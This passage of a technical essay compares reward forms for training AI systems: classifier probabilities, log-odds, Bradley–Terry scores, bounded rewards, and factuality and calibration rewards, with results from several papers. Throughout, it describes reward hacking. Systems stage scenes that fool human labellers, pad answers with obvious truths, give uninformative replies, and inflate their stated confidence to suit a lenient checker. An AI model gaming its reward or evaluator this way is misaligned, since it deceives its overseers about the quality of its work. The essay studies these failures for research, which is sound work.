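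The first participant had also asked what developers would do with a classifier of video clips, and how it would make a separate system pursue the concept behind the labels. Developers can use the classifier's output as a reward, as they already do when training robots, but getting the system to pursue the concept is harder. The best way to predict the labels may be to predict the labellers' mistakes too, in which case the classifier learns what looks happy to people instead of what is happy. A system trained on it might stage scenes that would convince someone who watched for 15 seconds. Graded scores have the same problem, because these scenes would also fool people who gave scores from 0 to 10. The other participant thought a utility function should apply to predicted future states of the world instead of video, but someone would still have to label those states.

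### Four rewards from one classifier

Let c be the classifier's probability that an outcome is good. A developer could use at least four different numbers as the reward: the hard label (1 if c is at least 0.5, otherwise 0), c itself, log c, or the log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)). The four tables that the robot cleaned earlier had probabilities of 0.95, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.05. If the base policy produces each of them a quarter of the time, the best policies under a KL penalty with β = 1 are:

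| Reward | Lowest and highest value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0 and 1 | 29.7% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 10.9% |
| c | 0 and 1 | 34.6% | 24.4% | 26.9% | 14.1% |
| log c | no minimum, 0 | 41.3% | 26.1% | 30.4% | 2.2% |
| Log-odds | no minimum, no maximum | 83.0% | 6.6% | 10.2% | 0.2% |

As β approaches 0, the hard label leads to A, B and C a third of the time each, while the other three rewards always lead to A.

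The rewards differ most for outcomes about which the classifier is almost certain. Suppose an honest success has a c of 0.99 and a strange output that fools the classifier has a c of 0.999999. With β at 1, a reward of c or log c raises the ratio of the strange output's probability to the honest one's by about 1% from its value under the base policy. The log-odds multiply that ratio by about 10,000. For two failures with c at 0.01 and 0.000001, a reward of c barely changes the ratio of the first's probability to the second's, while log c and the log-odds both multiply it by about 10,000.

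This helps explain why Singh and colleagues used log c for their robots. Even far from the goal, where c is close to 0 everywhere, its logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer. (Since log c is never above 0, every extra step can only lower the total, so a robot that could end an attempt early might have a reason to.)

With β at 1, the formula for the best policy turns log c into

π\*(x) = π₀(x)·c(x) / Z,

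where Z is the average of c under the base policy. If c is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the outputs with a c of 0.7 are good, and so on, then this is the distribution of good outputs under the base policy. Anyone could produce it without training, by drawing outputs from the base policy and keeping each with probability c. No output becomes more than 1/Z times as probable as before, much like the 1/a limit for a hard label. The protection depends on β, though. At β = 0.1 the factor is c to the tenth power, and table A becomes about 99 times as likely as table B.

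Even with no KL penalty, the rewards can lead to different actions when a plan has more than one possible outcome. Suppose the robot can choose an outcome with a c of 0.6 for certain, a coin toss between 0.99 and 0.3, or a coin toss between 0.999999 and 0.1. The average hard label and the average log c are highest for the certain outcome, the average c is highest for the first coin toss (0.645), and the average log-odds are highest for the second. If c is calibrated, its average is the plan's overall probability of a good outcome, so c is the right reward of the four for maximizing that probability. The log-odds lead to the plan with the lowest probability of success, because near-certainty in one outcome outweighs likely failure in the other.

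### When the log-odds reward becomes imitation

A classifier's probability also depends on what it learned to tell the good examples from. Suppose the positive examples come from a distribution d, and developers use an equal number of the base policy's own outputs as negative examples. As with the robots' visited states, the classifier with the lowest cross-entropy is

c(x) = d(x) / (d(x) + π₀(x)).

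Then 1 − c(x) is π₀(x) / (d(x) + π₀(x)), and dividing one by the other gives the odds:

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = d(x) / π₀(x).

If the reward is the logarithm of these odds and β is 1, the best policy is

π\*(x) = π₀(x)·(d(x) / π₀(x)) / Z = d(x) / Z.

The probabilities in d already add up to 1, so Z is 1 and the best policy is d itself. Training on this reward therefore teaches the policy to imitate the positive examples.

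For instance, suppose the base policy produces two outputs 90% and 10% of the time, while the examples contain each half the time. The classifier gives them probabilities of 0.36 and 0.83, or odds of 0.56 and 5. Multiplying these odds by the base rates of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5 and 0.5, the proportions in the examples. With log c as the reward, the same classifier would lead to proportions of 79% and 21%.

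The numbers of positive and negative examples don't have to be equal. Using nine negatives for each positive divides all the odds by nine, which subtracts a constant from the reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. Changing β does change the best policy. At β = 0.5 it is proportional to d(x)²/π₀(x), which favours whatever is common among the positive examples and rare under the base policy, and so exaggerates the difference between the two.

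A policy that matches d exactly produces a hidden Y only as often as it appears in the examples, but it also performs no better than they do. A developer who collects pictures of success and trains on the log-odds may believe that the robot is learning to succeed as often as possible, when it is learning to succeed in the same proportions as the pictures.

In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) try to maximise the probability of success itself, using only examples of successful outcomes. They point out that these examples don't determine that probability. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a state counts as success is proportional to its share of the examples divided by how often the user visited that state overall, and nobody recorded how often that was. In their example, a user tidying up puts things on shelves at eye level, while the robot's experience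 is mostly with shelves near the floor. Suppose 90% of the user's successes involve the high shelf and 90% of the robot's experience involves the low one. A method that assumes the user visits each shelf as often as the robot does will rate the high shelf 81 times as likely to count as success, even if the user doesn't care which shelf the robot uses.

According to Eysenbach and colleagues, earlier methods made this assumption without stating it. Their main method makes it too, but they also derive a version that guards against the worst case. They train a classifier to predict whether the task will eventually be solved, with weights chosen so that its odds, instead of its probability, equal the chance of success. A state certain to lead to success therefore gets a classifier output of 0.5. Their method completed simulated tasks such as picking up a hammer and knocking in a nail, which none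 of the earlier methods they compared it with could do. It also lets people give examples of results they couldn't achieve themselves, unlike imitation of full demonstrations.

### Comparisons between pairs

The reward models behind chatbots combine the two forms differently. Developers fit them to people's choices between answers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r is the score, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

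σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If r(A) − r(B) is 0, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. When people chose A, the training loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). This is the cross-entropy of a classifier that sees a pair of answers and predicts whether the first is better. The policy, however, is later rewarded with r for a single answer.

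People's choices between answers can't fully determine the scores, because adding a constant such as 100 to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the differences between them. Under a KL penalty this is harmless, because the constant cancels when the new probabilities for that prompt are rescaled. But it matters if a developer accepts every answer that scores above a fixed threshold, because the same threshold could be lax for one prompt and strict for another.

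The size of a difference is also easy to misread, because it measures how consistently people choose one answer, not how much better that answer is. If 99% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the difference is about 4.6. If only 60% prefer an answer with safer medical advice, because the other answer's danger is hard to see, the difference is about 0.4. A policy trained on these scores would give up safer medical advice for correct spelling. When everyone agrees, the best-fitting difference is infinite, so the difference developers get depends on when they stop training.

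*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and proposes a simple classification algorithm in place of Bradley–Terry. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-N, which ignores the size of the scores, but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of each difference determines how far the probabilities move. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead treats Bradley–Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic model of an answer's quality.

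If people rate each answer, developers can fit the score by regression instead. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared the two methods on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The best regression model got 93.0%, and the best Bradley–Terry model, which also used data on how strongly people preferred the chosen answer, got 92.7%. Further training the regression model on comparisons gave 93.7%, probably because the ratings and comparisons contained different information. These differences are small, and the benchmark uses ordinary pairs of answers, so it doesn't test what happens when a policy searches for high scores.

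### Utility as a probability of success

Any utility with a lowest value m and a highest value M can be rewritten as a probability. Define

s(x) = (u(x) − m) / (M − m),

and imagine that after outcome x somebody draws a lottery ticket that wins with probability s(x). A plan's overall chance of winning is the average of s, which rises and falls with the average of u. A system that maximises its chance of winning therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises utility, including choices between risky plans.

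For the vase example, m is −11 and M is 8. Plans A to E have winning probabilities of 0.95, 1, 0, 0.05 and 0.84. Suppose the robot must choose between plan E, which leaves the room slightly untidy, and a coin toss between B and C, which breaks the vase half the time. E has an intended value of 5 and the coin toss −1.5. Their winning probabilities are 0.84 and 0.5, so a robot rewarded by winning probability chooses E. With correct hard labels, E gets a reward of 0 and the coin toss an average of 0.5, so the robot takes the coin toss. Hard labels give E and C the same reward, although E only just fails and C is a disaster.

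A classifier can learn the softer version. Ayoub and colleagues prove that when the labels are numbers between 0 and 1, the prediction with the lowest average cross-entropy is their mean. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, therefore recovers s if the training labels are the values of s, or yes-or-no labels that are "yes" with probability s. They warn against absolute error, which is minimized by predicting the median. For yes-or-no labels, the median is the majority label, so the trade-offs would disappear again.

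Yes-or-no judgments from many people can give s, but only if people's thresholds for calling an intended value "good" are spread evenly between −11 and 8, which is a demanding condition. In that case, 84% of people will call plan E good, and this share equals s. If everyone has a threshold of 7, nobody approves of E, and the classifier learns the hard label however many people take part. A probability of 0.84 can therefore mean that an outcome is 84% of the way from worst to best, or that it has an 84% chance of being good enough. These two meanings lead to different choices of plan when the remaining 16% could be a disaster.

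The equivalence also requires known limits on the score. If the best conceivable outcome scored a million points instead of 8, all five of the robot's plans would have nearly the same winning probability. An error of 0.01 in the classifier's output would then correspond to about 10,000 points, compared with 0.19 on the original scale. The equivalence would still be exact, but the classifier would have to be far more accurate to preserve the important differences between the plans.

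Abraham, in *Reducing Scalar Rewards to Binary Success*, a Stanford course project, extends the argument to tasks with many steps. Suppose each step has a reward r between −R and R, and later rewards count less by a factor of γ per step. Replace this with a process that has no reward. After each step, it ends with probability 1 − γ, and when it ends, it does so in success with probability 1/2 + r/(2R) and in failure otherwise. If V is the original total reward, then the probability of ending in success is

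1/2 + (1 − γ)V / (2R).

With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, a robot that earns 1 at every step has a total reward of 10 and a success probability of 1, while one that earns nothing has a success probability of 0.5. The same policy maximizes both the total reward and the probability of success, even for rewards such as running speed, which have no natural point of success. In Abraham's experiments, agents that learned this probability did about as well as agents that predicted the total reward with squared error, and somewhat worse than C51, which divides the total into bins.

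So the second participant in the argument about Hibbard was right that utilities and classifiers are interchangeable in theory if the utility is bounded and the labels are soft, which ordinary yes-or-no labels are not.

### Classification losses for predicting reward

The same participant added that a model with categories sometimes works better for predicting a number. This is true, but using categories this way changes the loss, not the reward. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) studied value functions, which predict how much reward will follow an action. They trained networks with cross-entropy to assign probabilities to a row of bins, then used the probability-weighted average over the bins as the prediction.

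Putting each target in its nearest bin would lose information, and the errors would build up because value functions learn partly from their own earlier predictions. One remedy splits the target between the two nearest bins, so 7.3 becomes 70% in bin 7 and 30% in bin 8. This preserves the exact number but did worse than squared error on a set of Atari games. The best method spread each target over about six neighbouring bins. Compared with squared error, it improved results by about 30% on Atari games with one type of large network and by 67% on robotic manipulation. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and changing targets.

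If the Atari points had rewarded the wrong thing, a better value function would have helped the agents find more of it.

### A score with and without a ceiling

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, ran an experiment that comes close to comparing the log-odds, log c and c. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to a public set of about 33,000 comparisons and used it to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One run used the raw score as the reward. Another used

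σ(r − r₀),

where r₀ is the score of a reference answer from the model before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. A third run used the logarithm of a similar probability.

A language model then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. After correction for length, a win rate of 50% means no change. The model trained on the raw score won 0.1% of the time, the one trained on the logarithm 47.6%, and the one trained on the probability 70.8%. With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse and their average length more than doubled.

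The probability levels off as the score keeps rising. An answer that scores 5 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.993, and one that scores 10 points above gets 0.99995, so the policy gains almost nothing from the last 5 points. If those points come from the reward model's errors, training does little to push the policy toward them. The logarithm of the probability also levels off at the top but has no lower limit. It did worse here, but that run also used a higher reference point, so the missing limit may not be the reason.

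Another method also put a ceiling on rewards, by clipping them to within one standard deviation of a running average, but the model trained with it won none of its comparisons. The running average changes with the policy's own scores, so the ceiling can rise as they rise. Rescaling rewards between the lowest and highest seen so far gave a win rate of 67.0%, and averaging five reward models gave 60.7%.

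Fu and colleagues also give a reason that has little to do with false rewards. Very large rewards destabilize the predictions of PPO's critic, a second network trained to predict the coming reward. This fits the results with other models and algorithms. With PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed when trained on raw scores but stayed stable when trained on the probability. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which compares answers within a group and has no critic. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward.

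The training method therefore partly caused the collapse, and the KL penalty in the main comparison was weak. In a separate test, a penalty ten times as strong also raised the win rate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the probability does little to improve the best model at any point in training. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons by hand and preferred the trained model's answers 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the language model's 68.5%.

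### Full marks or partial credit for facts

The strictest form of a bounded reward is a hard label, and one experiment compared it with partial credit for factual accuracy. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, to make fewer false statements. For each answer, a larger model looked for contradictions between the answer and relevant web pages. The reward was 1 if it found none and 0 otherwise. A rival reward, VeriScore, was the percentage of an answer's claims that the evidence supported. A third was a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The results for the larger model, in percent, were:

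| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score for general helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The two factual rewards produced about equally accurate long answers, but training with the graded reward, the share of supported claims, made the answers much less helpful. The smaller model showed the same pattern, scoring 38.4 for helpfulness under the graded reward and 43.0 under the yes-or-no one.

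The graded reward can go wrong because padding an answer with obvious truths raises its score. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.8, and adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 0.9 while leaving both errors in place. Under the all-or-nothing reward, this padding doesn't raise the score, so the policy has to remove the errors. In the experiment, the model trained on partial credit tended towards vague, high-level statements. The model trained on the all-or-nothing reward wrote biographies with 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of true claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

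Chen and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no rewards are harder to exploit, but their main comparison changed more than the form of the reward. VeriScore extracts claims and checks each for support, while the yes-or-no method looks for contradictions in the whole answer. They therefore turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward by accepting every answer with a score of at least 0.5. The answers still lost quality, which isn't surprising because an answer can pass that test with half its claims wrong. They also had the contradiction checker give a factuality rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, and the policy learned to exploit the checker's bias towards certain styles. This second test is better evidence for the yes-or-no form because the checker stayed the same.

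The yes-or-no reward also had a loophole, because it did not require an answer to be useful. An answer that contains almost no information contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1. In one test with β at 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling β prevented this.

"I don't know" also earned a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. Chen and colleagues found that the larger model gave this response to 55% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, and that its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. The best policy for a yes-or-no reward should behave this way. If the base policy never gets a question right and says "I don't know" 1% of the time, the restricted base policy always says "I don't know". If the base policy is right 50% of the time and says "I don't know" 1% of the time, the restricted policy is right 98% of the time.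 The restricted policy favours the correct answer here only because it preserves the base policy's proportions, since the reward is the same for both responses.

### Guessing and stated confidence

The more common reward for questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess can then only help, and the model has no reason to distinguish between a guess and something it is sure of. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence along with its answer and adds a term based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, we can write such a reward as

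y − (q − y)².

A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

If an answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Because p² always rises with p, the model gains nothing by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, even though it could predict that failure perfectly. An answer that is certainly wrong earns 0, one with an even chance earns 0.25, and one that is certainly right earns 1.

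This result requires the correctness term. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a baseline whose reward depends only on the Brier score. Under that reward, a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns as much as a correct answer given with full confidence.

The combined reward is graded, but it still relies on a yes-or-no check of each answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the checker accepts wrong answers with probability α, the best confidence to state is the chance that the checker will accept the answer, p + (1 − p)α. With α at 0.5, a model whose answer has a 20% chance of being right would learn to state 60% confidence.
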